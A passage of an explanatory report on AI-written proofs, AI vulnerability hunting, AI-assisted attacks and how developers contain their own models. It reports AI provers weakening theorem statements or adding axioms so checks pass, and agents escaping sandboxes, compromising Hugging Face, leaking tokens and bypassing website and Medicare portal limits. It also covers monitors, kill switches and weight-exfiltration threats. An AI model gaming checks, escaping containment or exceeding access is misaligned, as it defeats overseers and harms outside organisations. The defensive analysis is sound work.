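The correct answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. But the AI declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. A statement with an impossible condition is true whatever it concludes, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the faulty step. All the specially trained models in the study silently changed statements in this way, and those best at formalising correct statements did it most.

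Other experiments found similar problems. Lean accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level mathematical statements that one agent produced, but only 60.5% of the agent's statements were faithful to the original. Another study found AI-written program specifications that accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematical papers in October didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed.

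Most of these tests measure how well AI states a problem. Older benchmarks of AI-verified code mostly supplied the specification and measured whether the model could prove it. In 2025 and early 2026, the leading models often wrote code that passed such a benchmark's tests, but the models could not complete the proofs. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* asks coding agents to write the specification as well as the code and proofs. Its introductory example is a Python function that adds two whole numbers. A reader judges whether each of two Lean versions compiles and which one captures more of what the function should do.

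### Proofs that exploit a loophole

The mistakes in VEIL's definitions seem to have been honest. Dalal never caught Claude adding hidden assumptions. When a faulty definition had made a theorem too weak, Claude proved the stronger version from the paper, although the weaker one would have been easier. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one supervised project, and the team could report only the cheating it noticed.

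Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing a proof may find it easier to weaken the statement than to report a bug. AlphaProof Code's fixed specifications remove that option. Dalal similarly instructed Claude never to change a definition or theorem statement without permission, but that rule relied on Claude's cooperation.

Von Hippel and Dougherty describe ways to cheat without changing the statement to be proved. An AI can add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Some axioms are standard in mathematics but make a theorem useless for a particular purpose. For example, a proof that a solution exists may no longer provide a way to calculate it. Some proof tools also deliberately let experts bypass the checks. In ACL2, a user can mark a piece of code as trusted, and von Hippel and Dougherty use this to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A human colleague who sees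 the mark will read the code carefully, but someone who looks only at the final "proved" won't.

The tools themselves also have bugs. When von Hippel and Dougherty wrote, the public bug list for Agda, another proof language, had 83 entries labeled "false", which marks ways to prove a false statement. Developers had closed 74 of them. Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident, but an AI in training might make millions of attempts and get a reward whenever one works.

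The two authors propose the same remedies as von Hippel's research programme, sturdier checkers and better tools for specifications. A Lean user who commented on their essay suggests the simpler precaution of writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. People make mistakes too, but they are unlikely to make exactly the ones a dishonest prover needs.

The *Keel* project is an example of careful reporting. It lists every axiom behind its theorems, which are Lean's three standard ones and two that describe how C code interacts with outside functions and with assembly code. A reader doesn't have to trust Claude or Gemini, but does have to accept those five axioms, the specification and Lean itself.

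### Assumptions about hardware and cryptography

A guarantee backed by a valid proof of the right statement can still fail if the hardware doesn't behave like the proof's model of it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The program follows every rule in the model, which assumes that reading memory never changes it. Von Hippel and Dougherty describe this as an attack on people's understanding of the chip.

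One response is to make the proof's model of the machine less specific. A proof that allows for any value in a memory cell that an attacker might disturb still holds if the attacker succeeds. But many useful theorems are false under such loose assumptions, since hardly any program can work correctly if its memory may change at random. A more detailed model, on the other hand, gives people more lines to review. AI-written proofs make this choice more pressing, because once a proof has ruled out a program's ordinary bugs, an attacker has more reason to look for places where the model is wrong.

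Cryptographic proofs depend on a further kind of assumption. Chaudhuri and colleagues give two types of proof for Signal. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key. Computational proofs, which are more realistic, typically show that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem, such as one about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions). The protocol is secure if that problem is too hard to solve in practice. Nobody has proved that it is, but cryptographers believe so because many people have tried to solve it and failed.

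AI can now try as well. Trail of Bits discusses a paper from Anthropic with new quantum algorithms for lattice problems. They run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n to the power of log n, where n is the size of the problem. For n = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for an exponential method that takes 2ⁿ steps. However, the paper states that the attacks aren't practical at the sizes used in current standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Trail of Bits agrees that the standards hold up for now, but wants experts to reassess the strength of the standards' keys.

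These results matter for Signal because its handshake combines an older method, based on elliptic curves, with a newer one based on lattices. Normally an attacker would have to break both. Signal added the lattice method because a large quantum computer could break elliptic curves. A practical quantum attack on lattices would therefore defeat both. The Lean proofs would remain valid, since they only show what follows if the assumptions hold, but they would no longer give Signal's users any reason to think their messages were private. Signal would have to replace the lattice method and prove the new version secure. AI could probably write most of that proof, but the new version could not protect messages that someone had already recorded to decrypt later.

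## What AI bug-finding has shown about deployed software

AI has written proofs about a few hundred entry points in open-source libraries, but almost all the software people rely on has no such proofs. Its makers instead find flaws and patch them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The aim was to fix them before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks.

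### The open-source scan

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

The model was better at finding flaws than at rating them, since about three in ten of the real ones were less serious than it had rated them. Anthropic's estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws comes from applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 reports, which gives about 3,870. This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the estimate is too high. But it also leaves out the 16,817 flaws that the model rated medium or low, and a few of those may be more serious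 than their ratings.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that forges security certificates, so an attacker could run a fake bank website that a visitor's browser would accept as genuine.

### Where the queue forms

Finding a flaw makes nobody safer until several people have done more work:

1. Claude reports a suspected flaw.
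2. A reviewer at one of the six firms reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
3. Anthropic or the firm sends the report privately to the software's maintainers, who normally have 90 days before the details become public.
4. The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. Users install the patch.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's early figures for reports and patches. The latest come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November:

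| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

(The November figure for suspected flaws includes finds by other Claude models, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.)

Suspected flaws first wait for review. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2% of those real. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to check findings is the bottleneck.

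Maintainers have a backlog too. Between the two dates, they received about 21 new reports a day and released about three fixes a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500, and clearing them at the same pace would take almost four years. That estimate is too high because some of the reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, but the backlog was still growing.

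Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the results are worse than Anthropic's totals suggest. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Only 217 were marked as fixed, about a third of the 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, but the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

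Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses this objection because it contains a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. Once Anthropic publishes a finding, readers can check that it matches its earlier hash, but they still can't check the thousands of findings that Anthropic hasn't published.

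Anthropic has tried to shorten the review queue by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, and by offering a scanner whose results maintainers check themselves. Both measures mostly shift the review work to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic and filed them over several days to soften the impact on his team. By 6 November he had analysed 34 of them, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities.

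That is far below 94.2%. If nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed curl's reports first, that may explain some of the difference. The definition of "real" probably matters too. The dashboard counts a bug as real even if its maintainers already knew about it or won't fix it because it falls outside their threat model. A maintainer may not consider such a bug a vulnerability. The curl project was so overloaded that it announced it would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026.

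Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But even a rich company can still fall behind. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a recorded meeting at Microsoft in May, where a manager said that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

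Anthropic's patch count doesn't include whether users have installed the patches. A published patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, and they can use it against anyone who hasn't updated. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Hurrying can also cause problems. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) writes that mass patching of AI-found flaws seems to have partly caused recent outages in the US.

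### Firefox and OpenSSL

Mozilla, which maintains the Firefox browser, is the best example of a maintainer that kept up with the bugs AI found. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). Mozilla then tested Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 more. Including bugs found by other models, it fixed 423 security bugs in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined (Galois, *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*).

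The same numbers are also worrying. People had tested Firefox for many years and Opus 4.6 had just searched it for flaws, yet a stronger model still found hundreds more.

Anthropic's dashboard lists one critical flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw, CVE-2026-45447, is a memory-safety bug in the function that checks signed messages. If a message's list of signing algorithms is empty, OpenSSL releases memory that belongs to the program that called it. The program may then use that memory after something else has overwritten it.

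According to VulnCheck, the company AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. If two defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker probably can too.

### Bugs that don't crash anything

Memory errors often make a program crash, so tools can confirm them relatively easily, but logic bugs rarely cause crashes. In December 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well AI can find logic bugs. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the details.

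The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. Claude had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. Claude succeeded if any input made the fixed and unfixed versions give different results. In half the trials, the researchers also told Claude the rule the code was supposed to follow.

The comparison covered four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests whether suspected bugs are real. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show that the code is correct and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails. The other two methods combine the model with an older tool, either a fuzzer or a symbolic execution engine, which works out what inputs would send a program down a particular path.

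| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| AI-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

The older tools only hindered the work. In the last trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

Stating the rule made a large difference, and such a rule is a small specification. Writing down what software should do therefore helps people find bugs even if they never attempt a formal proof. Better models depend less on stated rules. In code review without them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

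The scoring method wouldn't work for an unknown bug, because there is no fixed version to compare with. A person has to decide whether a strange result is wrong, which adds to the review queue. The 21 bugs were also public, so the models might have seen some of them in training. That can't explain the new bugs found in the second part of the study, which were in macOS, the Rust compiler, Linux's eBPF verifier and a hardware security project called Caliptra.

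### How attackers are using AI

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its report *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software written for red teams that lets an AI agent carry out an attack. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to better ones. Artex, the most prominent of the frameworks, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

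Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and told an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no further instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets someone type database commands where the program expects ordinary text. CrowdStrike, the security company that studied the case, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

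None of the weaknesses in the NCSC's cases were new, and the agency says good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Garrity likewise finds that attackers are exploiting almost none of Glasswing's published flaws. So far, defenders seem to have made more use of newly found flaws than attackers, who have mostly used AI to exploit old ones faster.

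For most organisations, routine work is therefore at present a better use of money than proofs. They can install existing patches, require a second login step and disconnect machines that don't need to be on the internet. A proof that a library never crashes would not have stopped the SQL injection in Argentina, and it would not help with a forgotten password or key. The NCSC warns that an AI agent can now find these in minutes.

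But the NCSC's evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Today's frameworks are easy to detect, whereas a state that quietly used a new flaw might not appear in the data. The NCSC's David Chismon also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defences.

Old weaknesses may soon not be the only concern. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned all organisations to reassess their risk. Two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills, although it contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, so an organisation that takes three months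 to patch falls far short.

### Can patching keep up?

Galois, which sells formal verification, argues that defenders will lose any race to find bugs because an attacker needs only one, so it recommends formal proofs instead. In its study of AI-written proofs, Anthropic also says the standard defences are no longer enough.

Others expect the race to end. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. Despite the queues, Anthropic is confident that Glasswing can help make important code far safer.

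AI bug-finding protects software better when defenders find the same flaws as attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side's model finds 90% of them, and the defenders patch everything they find. If the two searches are independent, the attackers are left with, on average, 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 flaws that the defenders missed. If both models find the same 90, the attackers are left with none. The OpenSSL case suggests some overlap, but nobody knows how much.

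Security also depends on who has the better model. A defender who had relied on Opus 4.6 to secure Firefox would have missed most of what Mythos Preview found soon afterwards. This is a good argument for giving defenders strong models first, as Glasswing does, but the advantage lasts only until attackers have equally strong models. New code also introduces new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

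Memory-safe languages such as Rust can remove a whole class of flaw without requiring proofs about each program. The compiler rejects code that might misuse memory, unless the programmer marks it as unsafe. Of the 95 vulnerabilities with public identifiers on Anthropic's November dashboard, 65 (68%) are labelled as memory errors, close to the 70% often quoted for software in general.

Four of the ten critical entries are not memory errors, including the wolfSSL flaw that allowed forged certificates and a flaw that let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat. Rewriting the software in Rust, a memory-safe language, could have preserved both. In the logic-bug study, eight of the 21 bugs came from image-png, a library already written in Rust. Drescher (2026) says in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* that the spread of memory-safe languages is already shifting attention to logic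 bugs.

Rust's guarantee also depends on its compiler. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is safe, and it found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler bug that allowed this had existed for more than seven years. An attacker would usually need a programmer to have already written such odd code, so this is a much smaller problem than an ordinary memory error in C. It matters more if an untrusted AI writes the code.

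There is more enthusiasm for large rewrites than evidence for them. The best-known results come from Google's Android, where engineers mostly left old code alone and wrote new code in memory-safe languages. Google reported in 2024 that the share of Android's vulnerabilities due to memory errors had fallen from 76% in 2019 to 24%. This strongly supports writing new code in Rust, but it is weaker support for translating millions of lines of old code, because a translation can introduce logic bugs that the original didn't have. The rewritten software on DARPA's quadcopter withstood a red team, but engineers had also proved parts of it correct, and it was far smaller than a browser.

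The security researcher Halvar Flake favours the simpler method of reducing the attack surface, which is the code that an attacker can reach. In *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026), he calls it "the one thing that reliably works". Claude flagged the 493 issues in 25 open-source projects. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that they included protections that were silently switched off, and weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH. Removing an unused feature needs no specification and removes all of the feature's flaws, including logic bugs that nobody has found, but it can't protect the features that people use.

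These methods suit different code. A parser for untrusted files has a fairly clear specification, so it is a good candidate for Rust or a proof of correctness. An office chat program's rules about who may read what are harder to specify, so its makers will probably depend on finding and patching flaws for some time.

### How many flaws remain

A count of the flaws found doesn't show how many are left. In May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) warned against reading too much into Mythos's first scan of curl, which had found a single low-severity problem. The warning proved justified in October, when *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the project was bringing its next release forward because of one significant flaw and would fix 21 others in the same release.

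Flaws also remain in software with far larger security teams. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed in the months before October. One takes over a Linux machine without its user doing anything, and another runs an attacker's code through Chrome after a single click.

The method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake could also roughly estimate how many flaws are in a program. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are 30 ÷ ¼ = 120 in total. The two teams have found 60 different flaws between them, so another 60 would remain.

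The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. AI models with similar training probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For example, if the two lists had 25 flaws in common, the method would give a total of 48, however many hard flaws both teams had missed.

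It is even harder to know what would have happened without Glasswing. Attackers might never have found most of the flaws it fixed, or AISLE and others might have fixed them anyway. The lack of attacks on these flaws could mean that the patches worked or that the flaws were never very useful to attackers. Publicity about Mythos may also have encouraged attackers to try AI sooner.

Comparing projects that use Anthropic's new scanner with those that don't would not settle this, because maintainers who volunteer for regular scans are probably more careful to begin with. If more projects volunteer than Anthropic can scan at once, it could choose at random which ones go first and compare how often attackers break into the projects in each group.

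## Case reports from AI developers securing their own systems

An AI developer can secure its own computers without waiting for the thousands of maintainers who fix the world's software or for everyone who has to install the patches. In 2026, after several AI agents acted outside the limits their developers set, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what went wrong and what they changed.

Developers have to consider two threat models. In one, people steal or sabotage the model's weights. The attackers may be outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service, or employees and contractors who already have a login. A thief only needs to copy the weights, while a saboteur might alter them so that the model fails at a chosen moment.

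In the other threat model, the AI attacks the machines it runs on. It might look for a way onto the internet, take over more computers or interfere with the software that monitors it. It could also copy its own weights to an outside server, so defences against theft have to work against the AI too.

### Why one boundary is a smaller task

jbash's objection to partial hardening is weaker here, because an AI inside a developer's network can attack only what it can reach, and the developer decides what that is. Suppose a training job can reach five services, each 99.9% likely to be secure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open to attack is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, compared with over 99.9% for 10,000 such targets.

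The developer can also remove a service, install a patch the same day or stop work altogether, which nobody can do for the whole internet. After an incident in July, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a developer bears much of the loss if someone steals its weights, so it has a stronger reason to pay for security than the users of a shared open-source library.

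A boundary like this can't be sealed completely, because researchers have to train the model and customers have to use it. It also covers only one developer's models and does nothing about open-weight models.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer can probably stop:

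| Level | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying leaked passwords |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A hacker who scans many companies for an unpatched server |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An employee who copies files before leaving |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | A spy agency with many companies on its list |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same agency's best people, working for years on one company |

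The scale is useful because calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. But AI now lets weaker attackers do what used to take stronger ones, so a developer that met level 3 in 2024 could fall below it without changing anything.

The top levels also remain hard to reach and hard to check. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, still listed much of the necessary hardware as something to develop or adopt. They also called for a specification of what top-tier red-teaming should involve. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, as their paper discloses. Without an agreed test, outsiders have little way to judge a developer's claim to have reached level 5.

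**Confidential computing** protects weights while a model is running. Companies routinely encrypt stored files, but a processor normally works on unencrypted data, so an intruder who controls the operating system could copy the weights from memory. The remedy is an enclave, a part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. In a typical design:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
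2. The processor starts an enclave and computes a hash of the software inside it.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
5. If both checks pass, the server sends the key to the enclave, which decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The Decoder describes an OpenAI proposal to build this into GPUs, the chips that run most large models, so that only authorised GPUs could decrypt the weights.

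This stops a cloud provider's administrator, a thief who takes a disk, and an intruder in the operating system, but not someone who finds a flaw in the approved software. A matching hash shows only that the software is the approved version, not that the version is secure. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and side channels may still leak data. The enclave does little against a misaligned AI, because it protects the model from the host machine, while the developer needs to protect the host machine from the model.

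**A secure weight module**, as Gekker and colleagues describe it, would go further by using specialised, tamper-resistant hardware to guard the weights against theft or misuse. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in comparable devices, which can sign a payment but have no command for revealing the key. A weight module could similarly accept a prompt and return an answer but have no command for exporting the weights, so even an administrator who controlled every other machine in the building couldn't copy them.

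The model's answers would then be the main way for information to leave. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a conversation produces 400 bytes of text a second. Even if every byte carried stolen data, one conversation would take about 79 years to leak the weights, though ten thousand simultaneous conversations would take less than three days. A limit on total output would therefore protect a research model well, but a popular chatbot has to produce too much text for the limit to be strict.

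The module would not stop anyone from misusing the model through its ordinary interface. It would also be much harder to build for a model in training, whose weights change constantly as thousands of chips exchange updates.

**Narrow permissions** limit what an AI agent can do. An agent speeding up a company's billing program, for example, could be allowed to read the billing code and run its tests for one hour, with no access to the salary database. Capabilities in the seL4 microkernel work the same way. Gekker and colleagues want such permissions to be fine-grained, follow a written policy and leave a record that auditors can inspect.

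Two OpenAI incidents show the value and limits of restricting credentials. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository. A token that expired within the hour and gave access to only one project would have been of little use to whoever found it. In the other incident, agents found developers' keys online and used them to get data from the US Census Bureau. OpenAI's permissions could not control which keys other people had left online, so the company would have needed a rule about which outside services the agents could contact.

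### Proving that an agent stays within its permissions

Permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that one such program enforces its rules whatever the AI does.

A language model produces text. To act, it needs a framework, an ordinary program that turns the text into actions such as opening a file. Moon and Varshney chose a very small framework called PocketFlow and verified its dispatch loop, the part that receives each requested action and passes it on. They proved that the loop follows three rules:

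- The agent can read files only inside a chosen workspace folder.
- It can use only tools on an approved list.
- It can take only a fixed number of steps.

Let sᵢ be the framework's state before step i, aᵢ the action the AI requests, and eᵢ the resulting event, meaning what the framework does to the outside world. The policy Π says whether a step is permitted. The theorem is that for every possible sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …,

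Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i.

An AI's goals and intelligence affect which sequence of requests it makes, but they don't matter to the proof because the theorem covers every possible sequence. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no code inside it, which may return any action, so the verifier must cover the requests of a loyal assistant, a malicious one and a random-number generator. If an agent that is supposed to summarise meeting notes asks for a payroll file outside its workspace, the loop blocks the request, whatever reasons the agent gives.

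The proof compares an abstract machine that obeys the policy with a model of the real dispatch loop. Moon and Varshney show that the two start in matching states, and that whenever the loop takes a step, the abstract machine can take a matching step that leaves them in matching states again. By induction, the loop never does anything the policy forbids. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and used Dafny's compiler to translate the verified loop into Python.

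The main assumption is that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. A flaw in Python, the operating system or the processor could give it one, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox. The trusted base also includes the policy, Dafny itself and the small piece of code that converts the model's text into actions.

How much protection the theorem provides depends on which tools are on the approved list. If one of them is a general command line, the loop still satisfies its rules, but the agent can do almost anything with that single tool. Approved tools can also be risky in combination. An agent that may read customer records and send email could send the records to a stranger. The policy can refer to the framework's state, so someone could add a rule that forbids email after the agent has opened a record, but PocketFlow's three rules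 don't include one. Rules about actions also can't ensure that the agent's summary of the meeting is honest.

Claude models wrote both the specification and the proof, which leaves the problem of who checks that the specification is right. To stop Claude from writing a specification that only described the existing code, Moon and Varshney had it state the safety property before it saw the code. They then tested the result in three ways, partly borrowed from *IronSpec*. In one experiment, on an agent that retrieved documents, they let Claude see the code first. The agent's data did not fit the template for the safety property, and Claude left one field empty. This made the rule about that field true of every run, and all three tests still passed.

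This is a much more modest goal than guaranteed safe AI because the proof only has to model a small program, which is also why the method worked. Dafny checked each path through the two test agents in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But the interface had only four kinds of action, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a commercial framework with dozens.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The July incident began during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got past the controls that isolated them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said the models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability.

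Verified isolation of the kind DARPA tested might have prevented this if the flaw was in software that a verified component could have replaced. OpenAI chose measures that were quicker to introduce. It put stronger sandboxes around code written by models, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and redesigned its network so that breaking into one part would not by itself open a path to the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks.

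OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every run that used tools. Simple detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

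On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

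The most reliable way to prevent this would have been to give the training environment no route to the internet, because any route is only as secure as the settings that restrict it. A formal check of those settings might also have caught the mistake, provided its specification ruled out any path from a training job to the outside and its model of the network included every service. The AI was apparently just trying to answer a research question.

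OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the other changes. If a research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A new system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. The output of frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. Moon and Varshney give the older example of a nuclear reactor whose control rods fall into place when the power holding them up fails.

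The 35 seconds begin when a person or a system gives the order. In September, the alert and its acknowledgement alone could have taken up to 18 minutes, which is a long time if the AI works quickly.

OpenAI also does not claim that its new boundaries are impossible to breach. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI had its strongest models attack them, and that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, among other things. As with Firefox, a stronger model may find more, so hypervisors and other isolation software are good candidates for formal proofs.

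Offline training also covers only one stage of a model's life. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, so its behaviour matters more. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. Sandboxing the model would not have made it fit for customers to use.

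OpenAI now thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new generation of models can behave in unexpected ways. A proof about a sandbox could support one step of such an argument.

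### Agents on other organisations' websites

In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but it did not notify the authorities until September.

Better security on the portal might have kept the agent out, but it would have protected only that website. Limiting the agent to an approved list of sites would have protected every site not on the list. If the agent's task required public figures from the portal, the list might not have been enough, and the agent would also have needed tight limits on its requests, such as being allowed only to download published tables. The three-month delay in telling victims was an institutional failure that no sandbox would fix, but a fixed deadline for telling them would have addressed it.

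Anthropic reported a similar problem in October. It said Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use (*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026)). Some of the sites belonged to government bodies. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, improved its monitoring and promised more frequent reports.

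The suspension nearly solves the problem for evaluations, because a test can usually run on a copy of a website, where a submitted form reaches no one. It doesn't help with internal use, because employees often need Claude to work with real sites. For that use, a framework like the one Moon and Varshney verified could treat reading a page and submitting a form as separate actions, and require a person's approval before the second. Such a rule would be easy to state for ordinary forms, but many sites also change something when a visitor follows a link.

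Most of these measures are established and basic. An offline network, expiring tokens, a list of permitted sites and an off-switch that fails safely would probably have prevented or shortened most of the incidents. Only the July incident, if it did involve an unknown flaw in the isolation, clearly required something stronger. The NCSC came to a similar conclusion about attacks on other organisations.

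### What developers' own reports leave out

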